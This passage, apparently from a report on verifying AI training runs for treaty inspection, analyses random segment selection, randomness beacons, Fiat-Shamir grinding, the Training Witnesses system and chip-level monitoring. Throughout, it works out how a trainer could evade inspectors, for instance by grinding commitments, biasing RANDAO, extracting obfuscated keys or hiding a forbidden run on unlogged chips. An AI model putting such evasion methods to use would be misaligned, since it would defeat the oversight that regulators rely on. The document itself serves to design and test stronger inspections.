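1. The trainer picks a random number *b* and deposits a commitment to it along with the root.
2. The inspector replies with a random number *a*, which it doesn't need to hide.
3. The trainer opens *b*, and both sides hash *a* and *b* together to get the draw.

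If either side picks its number at random, the other can't predict or steer the result. The trainer learns the result first, when it receives *a*, and could refuse to open *b* if it dislikes the result. This is a serious weakness in an ordinary coin toss, but an inspection already counts a missing opening as failure, so the trainer gains nothing by refusing.

It matters who commits first. If the inspector committed first and the trainer replied openly, the inspector would learn the result before the trainer did. It could then blame a lost connection and start again until the draw included a segment it wanted.

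This method takes little computation and is fair to both sides, but it doesn't convince outsiders. A trainer and an inspector who collude can agree on *a* and *b* in advance, and the record would look the same as an honest one.

Adding more participants makes collusion harder but brings back the problem of walking away. Suppose ten countries each commit to a number and then open it. The last to open knows the other nine numbers, so it can compute the draw with and without its own. If the others go ahead without a missing number, the last country can choose between the two draws by opening its number or withholding it. If the last *k* countries cooperate, they can choose among 2^k draws. *Pseudo-MDPs* (2025) analyses this "last revealer attack". *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) proposes randomising the order of opening, which prevents a country from planning to be last, although one country will still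 open last.

### The NIST beacon

The idea of a randomness beacon goes back to Michael Rabin's *Transaction protection by beacons* (1983), which dealt with problems such as signing a contract by email. Two parties who distrust each other provably can't sign one safely this way without a trusted intermediary, but a beacon that emits random integers can keep the chance of successful cheating small.

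NIST has run a beacon since 2013, partly because the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that public randomness would be useful for auditing voting machines. It publishes a record called a pulse once a minute. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, describe how the beacon makes one:

1. It hashes the outputs of at least two random number generators to get a local random value. The previous pulse already contained the hash of this value, so the operator can't change it now.
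2. It puts the local value in a record with the time, the hash of the next local value, and the outputs of some earlier pulses.
3. It signs the record.
4. It hashes the whole record, including the signature, to get the 512-bit output that users take as the random value.

Each pulse includes the output of the one before, so the operator can't change an old pulse undetected without changing every later one. This makes the values easy to check afterwards, but it doesn't show that they were unpredictable, so users have to trust the operator on that.

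Kelsey and colleagues describe several ways an operator or intruder could abuse that trust. A corrupted program could produce its "random" values by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key, so that they look random to everyone except an accomplice with the key. The program could also try many local values and publish the one that gives the most favorable output. If the signing hardware can make about a million signatures a minute, the program can choose among a million outputs. A trainer with a 5% chance of passing on any one output needs to try only about 20 on average to find one that passes.

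Even an honest program is vulnerable if its clock runs fast. It might produce a day's pulses in an hour, and anyone with access to the database could read them early. The beacon can limit this by including values from outside sources, because nobody can compute the later pulses until those values are known.

The NIST beacon would probably satisfy two American companies in a dispute, but a foreign government under inspection might not want to rely on a US agency. The reference by Kelsey and colleagues was also still a draft in January 2025.

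### drand

The drand network spreads trust over many organisations, which call themselves the League of Entropy. Each holds a share of a secret key that none of them knows. In each round they use their shares to sign the round number together, and the hash of the signature is the random value. drand's *Cryptography* page describes the mathematics.

Suppose there are three nodes, any two of which can sign. The secret key is 7. We hide it as the height at x = 0 of the line q(x) = 7 + 3x, and give the nodes the heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. One height alone says nothing about the key, since a line through that point could have any height at x = 0. Two are enough to find it:

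- from nodes 1 and 2: 2 × 10 − 13 = 7
- from nodes 1 and 3: (3 × 10 − 16) / 2 = 7

Each node keeps its share secret and publishes only the product of that share and a value *h*, which anyone can compute from the round number. Nodes 1 and 2 publish 10h and 13h, and the same arithmetic gives 2 × 10h − 13h = 7h, which is the signature the secret key would have produced.

With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide by *h* and recover the key. In drand, *h* is a point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying on the curve is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to reverse it. Every node picks its own secret and sends shares of it to the others. The key is the sum of all the secrets, so the network doesn't need a dealer who knows it. For a higher threshold, the nodes use a higher-degree polynomial in place of the line.

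The result is 7h no matter which two nodes contribute, so each round has exactly one valid value. Anyone can check that value with the network's public key. A node that withholds its contribution can't change the value, and the others can still compute it if enough of them remain.

The threshold must be more than half of the nodes. One drand network had 21 nodes and a threshold of 11, according to Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*. Corrupt nodes there would learn nothing about future values unless there were at least 11 of them. They could then compute every future value but not change any, as drand's *Security Model* explains. Prediction alone is bad enough for an inspection, because a trainer who can predict the draw doesn't need to bias it, and the prediction would leave no trace in the published values.

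The nodes can periodically replace their shares, which makes the old ones useless to a thief who has stolen only a few. Replacing them doesn't help once somebody has collected 11 shares from the same period, because the secret key stays the same.

An attacker who controls one node and blocks about half of the others can become the last node needed for the signature. The attacker then learns the value first and can delay its release. This doesn't help a trainer whose deposit has already closed, because honest nodes don't sign a round before it is due.

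drand's quicknet network has published a value every three seconds since August 2023, as drand (2023) announced. The League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* page recorded no downtime for the main network in the 90 days to 28 February 2026. Several of its test networks stopped for about 45 minutes in total in early 2024, as drand's *testnet ceremony post mortem* (2024) recounts.

Other beacons occasionally fail. The Algorand Foundation's *Brief Randomness Beacon availability incident* describes an outage of about 23 minutes. CURBy, a quantum beacon at the University of Colorado, succeeded in 99.7% of attempts during its first 40 days, according to Quantum Computing Report.

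Algorand's beacon uses a *verifiable random function*, which works much like drand's signatures but can have a single key holder. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable Random Sampling* that the key holder can compute the output for any input in advance, so it could collude with whoever chooses the input.

### Blockchain hashes

The hash of a future block on a public blockchain is hard to predict and easy to check, but whoever produces the block can influence it. A Bitcoin miner who finds a block with an unfavourable hash can discard the block and forgo its reward. Ferreira et al. (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, describe the use of block hashes as the most rudimentary of the methods they compare.

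Ethereum has a built-in random value called RANDAO. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each lasting 12 seconds. In each slot, one validator, a participant who has staked money for the right to take part, may add a block. The validator signs the epoch number, and the network mixes a hash of the signature into RANDAO. The validator can't choose its signature, but it can keep the signature out of RANDAO by skipping its block. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) explain in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* that someone who controls the last *k* slots of an epoch can choose among 2^k values this way.

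If a trainer's allies control 10% of Ethereum's roughly $80 billion total stake, they have the last slot of an epoch one time in ten and the last two slots one time in a hundred. Averaged over all epochs, this raises the trainer's escape probability only from 5% to 5.6%. With 30% of the stake, the probability rises to 7.9%.

These averages assume that the trainer can't choose the epoch. Validators learn their slots shortly in advance, so a trainer that can choose its deposit date could wait until its allies have the last five slots. The allies could then choose among 32 values, which raises the escape probability to 81%. If they hold 30% of the stake, they get the last five slots about once every two days. The two sides should therefore fix the epoch before anyone knows who will have its slots.

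A trainer that can pay for influence over the draw doesn't need allies with billions of dollars. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a program on Ethereum that lets a validator auction its choice of random value.

Alpturer and colleagues find that longer epochs reduce the gains from manipulation, and that large enough penalties for skipping blocks near the end of an epoch make honesty the best strategy. But they model validators who want to earn more from Ethereum. A trainer trying to hide a forbidden model might accept the penalty.

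### Verifiable delay functions

All these forms of withholding require someone to see the result in time to react. A *verifiable delay function* prevents this. Computing it takes a fixed number of steps that must follow one another, so extra chips don't make it faster, but checking the result is quick. One well-known design starts with a number *x* and squares it T times:

y = x^(2^T) mod N

"Mod N" means the remainder after division by N, a large number whose factors nobody knows. Each squaring uses the result of the previous one. A short proof lets others check *y* without repeating all the squarings.

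Suppose the draw comes from *y*, the starting number *x* comes from RANDAO, and T is large enough that a fast computer needs an hour to compute *y* from *x*. A validator has only seconds to publish or skip its block, so it has to decide without knowing which choice would help the trainer. The extra hour hardly matters for an inspection that follows weeks of training.

The method relies on the attacker not having a much faster computer. An attacker with the last five slots has about a minute to decide, so it would need a machine 60 times faster than expected. Anyone who knows the factors of N can also compute the result faster, so both sides have to trust how N was created.

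A delay function's output is predictable to anyone who can predict its input early enough. If 11 of drand's 21 nodes collude, they can compute next month's value today and run the delay function long before the trainer makes its deposit.

### From beacon value to segment numbers

Of these sources, drand comes closest to having all four properties. For the run with 1,000 segments and 29 replays, the procedure could be as follows.

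Before training, the two sides sign a statement that specifies the run identifier, the beacon and its public key, the number of replays, the program that will select the segments, and what to do if the beacon fails. Kelsey and colleagues recommend publishing a hash of the statement and program.

Before the deposit, the two sides name the drand round that the draw will use. For example, if the deposit closes at noon on Monday, the draw might use the first round due at or after noon on Tuesday.

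The day in between allows for inaccurate clocks and gives outsiders time to confirm that the root is in a public log. A much shorter margin can work if computers handle every step. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) built a system in which the owner of a dataset signs the number of the current drand round, and several independent servers register the dataset's hashes. The drand value published two rounds later selects the items for inspection. Each server must reject a submission that arrives less than a second before that value is due.

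A server must not simply move a late submission to the next round, because servers that received it at different times would then select different items. Karamuk and colleagues tested this rule in 630 trials with three servers, deliberately delaying many submissions. The servers accepted 807 submissions, and no two servers used different rounds for the same submission.

**On Tuesday.** Anyone can fetch the beacon value and compute the seed:

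Z = H(2 ‖ root ‖ run identifier ‖ round number ‖ beacon value)

The leading 2 keeps this hash separate from the Merkle tree hashes, whose inputs start with 0 or 1. Including the root and run identifier gives different runs different segments even if they use the same beacon round. The trainer could change the seed by changing its root, but this doesn't help while it doesn't know the beacon value.

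The program then turns the seed into a series of large numbers:

x_j = H(3 ‖ Z ‖ j) for j = 1, 2, 3, …

Dividing x_j by 1,000 and adding 1 to the remainder gives a segment number. The program skips repeats and stops when it has 29 different segments, which usually takes 29 or 30 hashes.

The draw should use the whole 256-bit hash. The first 10 bits alone would give 1,024 possible values for 1,000 segments. Values 0 to 23 and 1,000 to 1,023 would both lead to segments 1 to 24, making these segments twice as likely to be chosen as the others. With 256 bits, the difference is far too small to matter. Karamuk and colleagues avoid the problem another way, by discarding values from the incomplete last group and drawing again.

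After the draw, the trainer opens the 29 segments. Anyone with the root and the signed statement can repeat the calculation and confirm that these are the segments the draw selected.

### If the beacon fails or its operators take sides

If the beacon fails to publish the agreed round's value on time, the two sides must not switch to another round, because anyone who could see the value and block its release could then reject a draw they disliked and get a new one. With quicknet, the two sides can wait for the original value. Each signature depends only on the secret key and the round number, so the missing value is already determined, and the nodes can compute it once they are working again.

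The NIST beacon never publishes a pulse it has missed, so the rule would have to name the next pulse as a replacement. This gives a dishonest beacon operator one redraw for every pulse it skips. Whichever beacon they use, the two sides should name a second one in advance in case the first shuts down permanently.

Combining several beacons protects against dishonest operators. Bennett and Smolin, in *Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons*, show that adding the outputs bit by bit gives a random result if at least one beacon is honest and no operator can choose an output in response to the others. A dishonest operator who publishes last can choose an output that produces any total. Bennett and Smolin suggest placing the beacons so far apart that light couldn't carry one beacon's output to another before the other publishes.

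In the NIST design, each pulse contains the hash of the next local value, so two beacons can commit in one minute and reveal in the next. Neither can then adapt its value to the other's. But a dishonest beacon can still withhold its pulse, and the procedure by Kelsey and colleagues aborts the attempt if a pulse is missing. If the two sides then try again, the dishonest beacon's ally gets another draw.

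Bennett and Smolin also consider having beacons take turns, with each supplying some of the digits. For an inspection, this suggests using one beacon to draw 29 segments and a second to draw another 29, which doubles the number of replays. If the trainer can predict or control one beacon, the 29 segments drawn with the other still limit its escape probability to 5%. A late or missing value from one beacon also doesn't affect the other's draw.

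A cheaper option is to combine drand with the joint coin toss. The trainer deposits its root and a commitment to *b* by noon on Monday. The inspector then publishes *a*, and the trainer opens *b*, both before the drand round on Tuesday. The seed is a hash of *a*, *b* and everything in the earlier formula. If the inspector doesn't publish *a* in time, the draw uses zero instead. If the trainer doesn't open *b* in time, it fails the inspection.

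If the trainer is secretly working with 11 of the 21 drand nodes, it knows Tuesday's value in advance but doesn't know *a* when it makes its deposit, so it can't prepare for the draw. If the inspector is working with those nodes, it has to choose *a* without knowing *b*, so it can't steer the draw toward particular segments. If the trainer and inspector are working together, they can agree on *a* and *b*, but they can't predict the drand value. The trainer can foresee the draw only if both the inspector and 11 drand nodes are helping it.

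## Can the challenge be computed from the commitment itself?

A beacon or a joint coin toss needs someone other than the trainer to supply a random number after the trainer deposits its commitment. With a method cryptographers have known since 1986, the trainer can instead derive the challenge by hashing its own commitment. This works well for digital signatures but has a drawback for inspection by replay, because the trainer can privately try different commitments until one produces a challenge it likes.

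### Replacing the inspector with a hash function

Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *How To Prove Yourself*, wanted a smart card to prove its identity without revealing its secret. In the simplest version of their scheme, the card holds a secret number *s*, and everyone knows a matching number *v*, chosen so that s² · v = 1. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number whose factors are secret.) The card and the card reader repeat a short exchange:

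1. The card picks a random number *r* and sends z = r².
2. The reader sends a random bit, 0 or 1.
3. The card replies with y = r if the bit is 0, or y = r · s if it is 1.
4. The reader checks that y² = z for a 0, or that y² · v = z for a 1.

A forger who doesn't know *s* can prepare for either bit but not both. To prepare for a 1, for example, the forger can send z = r² · v and reply with *r*. The forger therefore passes each round half the time, and passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

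An inspection has the same three moves, with the root in place of *z* and the drawn segments in place of the bits. The reader contributes only random bits. Fiat and Shamir write that such a message "contains no information but its unpredictability prevents cheating". To turn the exchange into a digital signature, they replaced the reader with a hash function. The signer hashes the message being signed together with all the *z* values and uses the first bits of the hash as the challenge. Anyone who receives the signature can repeat the hash and check the answers.

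A trainer can do the same with its log. It computes

Z = H(2 ‖ root ‖ run identifier)

and turns Z into segment numbers as before, but without a beacon value. Then it publishes the root and the openings together. This is the Fiat-Shamir derivation of the challenge.

If the challenge is computed from the commitment, no inspector has to be present when the trainer finishes, and nobody can accuse the inspector of choosing segments to steal secrets. The trainer doesn't need a dated deposit, because the root determines the draw no matter when the trainer made the root. Anyone who receives the openings can check them years later, even if every beacon has shut down.

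The security argument treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary table with an independent random output for every possible input, which people can consult only one entry at a time. If the hash function behaves this way, the trainer can't tell which segments a root will select until it hashes that root, and changing one bit of the root gives an unrelated selection of segments. Rotem's bound on breaking a commitment relied on the same assumption.

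In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) discuss a recent attack on a widely used proof system. The cheater asks for a proof about a program that computes the same hash function used to generate the challenge. The attack doesn't apply to replay, because whether a segment passes doesn't depend on the challenge, but it shows that security with a random oracle doesn't guarantee security with a real hash function.

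Programmers' mistakes have done more damage so far. Orrù (2026) warns in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft specification, that several real systems left part of the statement out of the hash. A cheater could then compute the challenge and choose the missing part to fit it. The same could happen with a training log if the root covered only the weights and left out the optimizer state. The trainer could compute which segments would be drawn, then pick values for the optimizer's running averages that carry the weights from each segment's recorded start towards its recorded end.

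### Trying roots until one works

Even if the hash covers everything, the trainer can still choose what to hash. Suppose it has a log with 1,000 segments, 100 of them false, and the challenge is 29 segments derived from the root. It proceeds like this:

1. Compute the root and the 29 segment numbers.
2. If none of the 29 is false, publish the log.
3. Otherwise, change the salt in one leaf and go back to step 1.

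This is called *grinding*. The salt doesn't affect replay, so every version of the log works equally well for the trainer. A new salt changes one leaf and the ten hashes above it. The trainer then computes one hash for the seed and, on average, nine or ten more before it reaches a false segment and gives up on that version. Each attempt therefore takes about 21 hashes.

With a random oracle, each new root gives an independent draw, which misses every false segment with probability at most (1 − s)^k. The chance that at least one of T attempts succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

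escape probability ≤ T · (1 − s)^k

With 10% of the segments false and 29 draws, each attempt succeeds about 4.7% of the time, so the trainer needs about 21 attempts on average (1/0.047). These take fewer than 500 hashes, which an ordinary laptop can compute in about a thousandth of a second. By retrying until an attempt succeeds, the trainer can get every such log past a check that should catch 95% of them.

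Banning salts wouldn't help, because the trainer could instead change a digit in one of the checkpoints it invented for its false segments. Limiting each run to one deposit wouldn't help either, because the trainer can make all its failed attempts on its own computer and deposit only the log that passes.

Fiat and Shamir saw this problem in their own scheme. They considered a one-in-a-million chance of forgery low enough for a smart card, because a forger risks losing a card with each failed attempt. Even if a card costs only a dollar to make, each success costs about a million dollars. But someone forging signatures can check whether a signature will pass before sending it, and can discard a million failures at no risk. So for signatures, they raised the number of challenge bits from 20 to at least 72.

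Some later designs address this less carefully. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the answers of language models that run on many people's computers, has each computer post a Merkle root of its intermediate results, then hashes all the roots together to decide which results to check. Its security argument is that nobody can predict the selection when they commit. This holds for a computer that posts early, but the formula alone doesn't stop the last one to post from predicting the selection. That computer already knows all the other roots, so it can combine them with many versions of its own and post the version that gives the most favorable selection.

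### How many replays would be enough?

The inspector can respond as Fiat and Shamir did, by making each attempt so unlikely to succeed that no feasible number of attempts helps. A common target is a 2^-80 chance of success per attempt. A trainer who made 2^60 attempts, about a billion billion, would then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection.

For 10% false segments, the inspector needs the smallest *k* with 0.9^k < 2^-80:

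k > 80 · ln 2 / −ln 0.9 = 526.3

so it needs 527 draws. This agrees with the earlier rule that every doubling of the trainer's options costs the inspector six or seven more replays, since the trainer now has 80 doublings.

The 527 draws can include the same segment more than once. If the inspector never repeats a segment, the exact formula that Xia and colleagues use gives

escape probability per attempt = C(900, k) / C(1000, k)

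where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This first falls below 2^-80 at k = 405. (Xia and colleagues apply the formula only when the randomness appears after the trainer has sealed its log. With a self-derived challenge, it gives the chance for a single attempt.)

| False segments out of 1,000 | Replays for a 5% escape probability, with a draw the trainer can't foresee or repeat | Replays for 2^-80 per attempt, with a self-derived draw |
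|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 76 |
| 300 | 9 | 142 |
| 100 | 29 | 405 |
| 10 | 258 | 991 |

In the last row, the inspector has to replay so many segments that it can't miss all ten false ones. There are only about 2^78 ways to place ten false segments among 1,000, so any smaller sample that could miss them all would do so with a probability of at least about 2^-78, which is above 2^-80.

Replaying 405 segments takes 40% as much computing as the original run. It also exposes far more of the run, about 650 of the 1,001 checkpoints, which is 62 terabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. A trainer who publishes its proof has to show all of those checkpoints to anyone who wants to check it.

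A target of 2^-80 may not even be strict enough against a government. The world's Bitcoin miners together compute more than 2^80 hashes in a day, although their machines can't do anything else. Lowering the target to 2^-128 would require replaying 559 of 1,000 segments.

The inspector could instead make each attempt require more computation. For example, the rules could require the trainer to solve a puzzle based on the root, then hash the solution together with the root to get the challenge. If the puzzle takes 2^40 hashes, an honest trainer can solve it once in a few minutes on a modern GPU, while a forger has to solve it again for every attempt. A 2^-40 chance of success per attempt would then give the same protection as 2^-80 did without the puzzle, and the number of replays would fall from 405 to 230. Arnon and Yogev also put a puzzle before the challenge, but to stop attacks that build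 the hash function into the statement.

Shorter segments reduce the computation much further. Once there are many segments, the number of draws depends on the share that are false and barely on the total. OPEN-1B had 80,957 steps. If Gensyn had committed to the state after every step, the inspector could have replayed 527 single steps in about four hours on the full cluster, compared with 26 days for the whole run.

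This works only if a tenth of the steps are false. A forger could join 101 pieces of genuine training, so that only the 100 jumps between them were false. Each jump would be one step, so 0.12% of the steps would be false. A draw of 527 steps would miss every false step 52% of the time, so the forger would need about two attempts.

A self-derived challenge is therefore practical if each check takes little computation and a cheater must falsify a large share of what the inspector samples. Signatures meet both conditions, since a forger fails half of all possible one-bit challenges and checking an answer takes a few multiplications. Replaying large segments meets neither condition, particularly if the inspector is worried about a few false segments.

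### Adding a value the trainer doesn't know yet

Adding a later beacon value to the hash, as in the drand procedure described earlier, solves the problem. The trainer can still compute as many roots as it likes before the deposit, but it can't predict which segments any of them would select, so T is effectively 1 and 29 replays are enough again.

Karamuk and colleagues trace this method to audits outside AI. NIST's beacon project describes an audit in which the organisers publish a statement, then hash it with a later beacon value to get the sample. The cryptographer Ron Rivest suggested using the beacon instead of rolling dice for election audits. RFC 3797, a procedure for selecting committee members, likewise fixes the list of candidates before the announced random inputs exist.

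A beacon also keeps most of the advantages of a self-derived challenge. The inspector doesn't have to be present for the draw, and outsiders can repeat the calculation later if someone has kept the signed beacon value. However, the trainer needs a trustworthy timestamp to prove that it deposited the root before the value appeared. If nobody can supply one, a self-derived challenge with hundreds of draws is probably the best option left.

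Including the root in the hash gives no protection if the beacon fails. A trainer who learns the beacon value before the deposit can grind against it as if there were no beacon, and will again need about 21 attempts.

### Deriving a new draw at every stage

Grinding is even easier when the trainer commits to a run in stages and segments are drawn separately for each stage. According to *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ_1,…,Γ_μ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs* (2026), deriving challenges from commitments generally becomes exponentially less secure as the number of rounds grows, although some kinds of proof avoid this.

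Suppose a run has 25 epochs, the inspector replays 21 segments from each, and the trainer falsifies 10% of the segments in every epoch. Passing all 525 draws at once would take about 2^80 attempts. But if each epoch's root determines that epoch's draw, the trainer can work on one epoch at a time. Each attempt at an epoch passes with probability 0.9^21, or 11%, so an epoch takes about nine attempts. The trainer then keeps that root and moves on to the next epoch, so the whole run takes about 230 attempts. The epoch-by-epoch design of Nguyen and colleagues avoids this because its draws don't come from the roots alone.

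The extreme case is one draw for every training step. If each step has a 1% chance of replay, a trainer who can grind needs only 1.01 attempts on average to get a false step through, and about 505 attempts for 500 false steps. Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, makes a separate, self-derived decision after every step, so it needs some way to prevent grinding other than a large number of draws.

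### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma's software runs next to the training program, on the trainer's own machine, and writes a chain of signed records. The first record contains a *nonce* (a random number valid for one run), a hash of the starting state, a hash of the update program, and the first key for checking signatures. For each training step, the software then does the following:

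1. It records short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before the step, and a hash of the batch.
2. It records the same fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state after the trainer has run the step.
3. It hashes the nonce, the previous record and the new entries to get a number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is at most 0.01, it repeats the step with the declared update program and compares the results.
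5. It signs the record and adds it to the chain.

The replay happens on the trainer's chips right after the original step, so the trainer doesn't have to store thousands of checkpoints and the inspector doesn't need a cluster. The inspector reads the chain of records and checks the signatures, the links between records and the replay results. Liu and Sharma did this on a single processor core.

The software needs the state from before the step in case it has to repeat the step. While the chips are training, it copies the old optimizer state to the computer's main memory. It doesn't copy the old weights, because it can recover them by subtracting the update from the new weights.

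To prevent grinding, the hash in step 3 also includes secret key material, which the software hides from the trainer and replaces after every use. The trainer therefore can't compute the number before submitting a record. By the time it learns whether the software will replay the step, the record is fixed and the key material has been replaced.

**The weight fingerprint.** Handling billions of weights in full at every step would be too slow, so the software first shrinks them. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns, and hashes the much shorter result. Take a row of three weights, 1, 2 and 3, and a matrix with the single column 0.6, 0.64 and 0.48. The row shrinks to

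1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.48 = 3.32

Changing just one of the three weights changes this result. To keep it at 3.32, the trainer has to change at least two, for instance by adding 0.64 to the first and subtracting 0.6 from the second. With *l* columns, a hidden change has to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row.

This is much weaker than a cryptographic hash. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, but anyone who knows the matrix can work out which changes it misses, and the published records reveal the matrix. For this reason, the software also compares one randomly chosen weight whenever it replays a step. If a hidden change affects a share *g* of all the weights and leaves the optimizer state correct, the proof guarantees only that

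escape probability per false step ≤ 1 − 0.01 · g

This ignores the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. If g is 1%, the trainer could make 1,000 such changes and still escape 90% of the time without contradicting the proof.

Liu and Sharma tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They trained a model with 100 million parameters to behave differently on some chosen sequences and normally on others, using only changes that the fingerprint should miss. The fingerprint still detected every altered model they reported. Rounding is a likely reason, since such changes would leave no trace in exact arithmetic. Liu and Sharma claim security only against simple attacks of this kind.

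### Speed and detection in the tests

The tests covered language models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On a 2-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In a short run of a small model, the training loss was identical with and without it.

With 1% of steps replayed, the software reliably detected swapped and removed sequences as well as secretly added ones. This is a good result for a system that slows training so little.

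However, Liu and Sharma spread the false sequences evenly over the run, which makes many steps false. If a trainer packed them into five steps, there would be a 95% chance that the software replayed none of those steps. The detection rate depends on the number of false steps, which a careful trainer would keep low.

### The program that the trainer must not understand

The practical version of Training Witnesses depends on a program that runs on the trainer's machine and contains the secret keys. The program's code is obfuscated to make the keys hard to find. Liu and Sharma assume that this protection holds even though the trainer controls the rest of the software, the memory and the storage.

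If the assumption fails, the rest of the system offers little protection. A trainer with the secret keys could compute every draw in advance and grind as described above. It could also sign records of steps it never ran, or report successful replays that never took place. The theoretical version uses a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly instead of obfuscation, but Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation for speed.

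They gave the software to an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 and told it to work out the algorithm and produce a false record that would pass. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. Part of the checking code also shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, and they describe their protection there as best-effort.

One agent's failure in eight hours is weak evidence that a well-funded trainer with months to work would also fail. The protection may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what Liu and Sharma built, since few entrants would go to that much trouble, but a government inspecting a secret project could not rely on it.

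### Would grinding take 100 full trainings?

The second defence against grinding is a rule that each nonce allows only one attempt, and that an abandoned attempt counts as rejected. Liu and Sharma add that grinding would be impractical anyway, because with a 1% chance of replay, a cheater would need on average 1/0.01, or 100, full training runs to get one that passes.

That figure is wrong in most cases. If we consider only the sampling, and assume that a replay always exposes a false step, a run with *m* false steps passes with probability 0.99^m. The average number of attempts is therefore 1/0.99^m:

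| False steps in the run | Average number of attempts until one passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 20 |
| 458 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 |

The claim of 100 trainings is right only for about 458 false steps. The figure 1/0.01 is actually the average number of false steps until the software replays one. Grinding takes almost no extra compute for a trainer who needs only a few false steps, perhaps to plant a backdoor, but it is far less practical than Liu and Sharma suggest for one who fabricates thousands.

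An attempt doesn't have to be a full training run either. A trainer can put its false steps at the beginning and abandon the attempt as soon as the software replays one of them. With 458 false steps at the start, a failed attempt lasts about 95 steps on average. The 99 failures before a success would take about 9,400 steps, or 12% of a run as long as OPEN-1B's.

The rule about nonces therefore matters more than the cost of training. But a trainer could get a new nonce by registering again under another name, so inspectors would have to issue only one nonce for each declared run, just as they should accept only one deposited log.

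Liu and Sharma could also reduce their dependence on secret keys by using a public randomness beacon to choose which steps to replay. Their software already sends its records to a public website during training. The website could timestamp each group of records, and the next drand value, published at most a few seconds later, could be used to select steps from that group. The trainer would have to keep the states from those few seconds until the draw. Even if it had extracted every key from the program, it could not grind for a favorable draw. It could still fake the replays unless the inspector ran them on other machines.

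## How would this work for a very large run inspected under a law or treaty?

A trainer can commit to an accurate log and still break the rules, because the log doesn't show what its other chips were doing. Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips. It trains a permitted model on some of them and a forbidden one on 10,000 others, and deposits only the log of the permitted run. All 29 replays succeed, and so would a replay of all 1,000 segments, because the log correctly records the permitted run.

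The trainer chooses what to hash, so better hashes can't solve this problem. The inspector needs evidence from the hardware, either from the chips' memory or from the cables that connect them.

### Snapshots of the chips' memory

Shavit's 2023 framework combines chips that record what they compute, training logs used to explain those records, and a register of who owns each chip.

During training, each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit proposes that the chip's built-in software interrupt the work at random moments, about once every ten days in the worked examples. The software copies the weights to storage that the trainer controls, hashes them, and keeps the hash where only the built-in software can write.

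Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, and read the hashes. For each hash, the trainer must hand over the weights behind it and the log of the run that produced them. A piece of a large model contains millions of numbers or more, so an unrelated run would practically never arrive at the same weights. If the hash came from the forbidden run, the trainer has to hand over that run's log, forge one, or refuse. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

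The snapshots have to come at random moments, like the inspector's choice of segments, so that the trainer can't predict them. If every chip took its snapshot at noon, the trainer could load the permitted model at 11:59 and go back to the forbidden one at 12:01, and the hashes would all match the declared log.

Suppose the forbidden run lasts 30 days. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average takes at least one during the run with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence of the forbidden run with probability 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. If the inspector examines 29 chips,

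escape probability = (1 − 0.095)^29 ≈ 5.5%

So checking 29 of 100,000 chips gives almost the same protection here as checking 29 of 1,000 segments did against a log with 10% false segments.

The trainer gains little by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. The run needs the same total chip time, so the chips take about the same number of snapshots. Shavit proves that using more chips for a shorter time never makes detection less likely. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors get more rounds of sampling.

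If the law limits the size of a run, a snapshot from early in the run doesn't prove a violation, because the trainer could have stopped right after it. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

Checking the whole world would take many more inspections. Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to make 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of detecting, within 30 days, a run of 10^25 arithmetic operations hidden among 10 million chips. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Detecting a run a tenth of that size would take about ten times as many inspections.

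The framework depends on several things that nobody has yet shown to work together:

- Anyone who alters a chip must leave marks that an inspector can find.
- The built-in software must be able to find the weights in memory. It can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption.
- Governments must know who owns the chips. Shavit considers this feasible for new ones, because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, but many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

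Snapshots also slow training if the other chips have to wait. A run on 16,384 chips would have about 1,640 snapshots a day. If each one stopped the whole cluster for a second, the run would lose 27 minutes a day, or 1.9%.

### Recording the traffic on the cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre without changing the chips. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world must pass through a gateway device, which hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The trainer stores the traffic itself. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the trainer takes the matching data to a separate verification facility, which checks whether the declared work produced it. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 picks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

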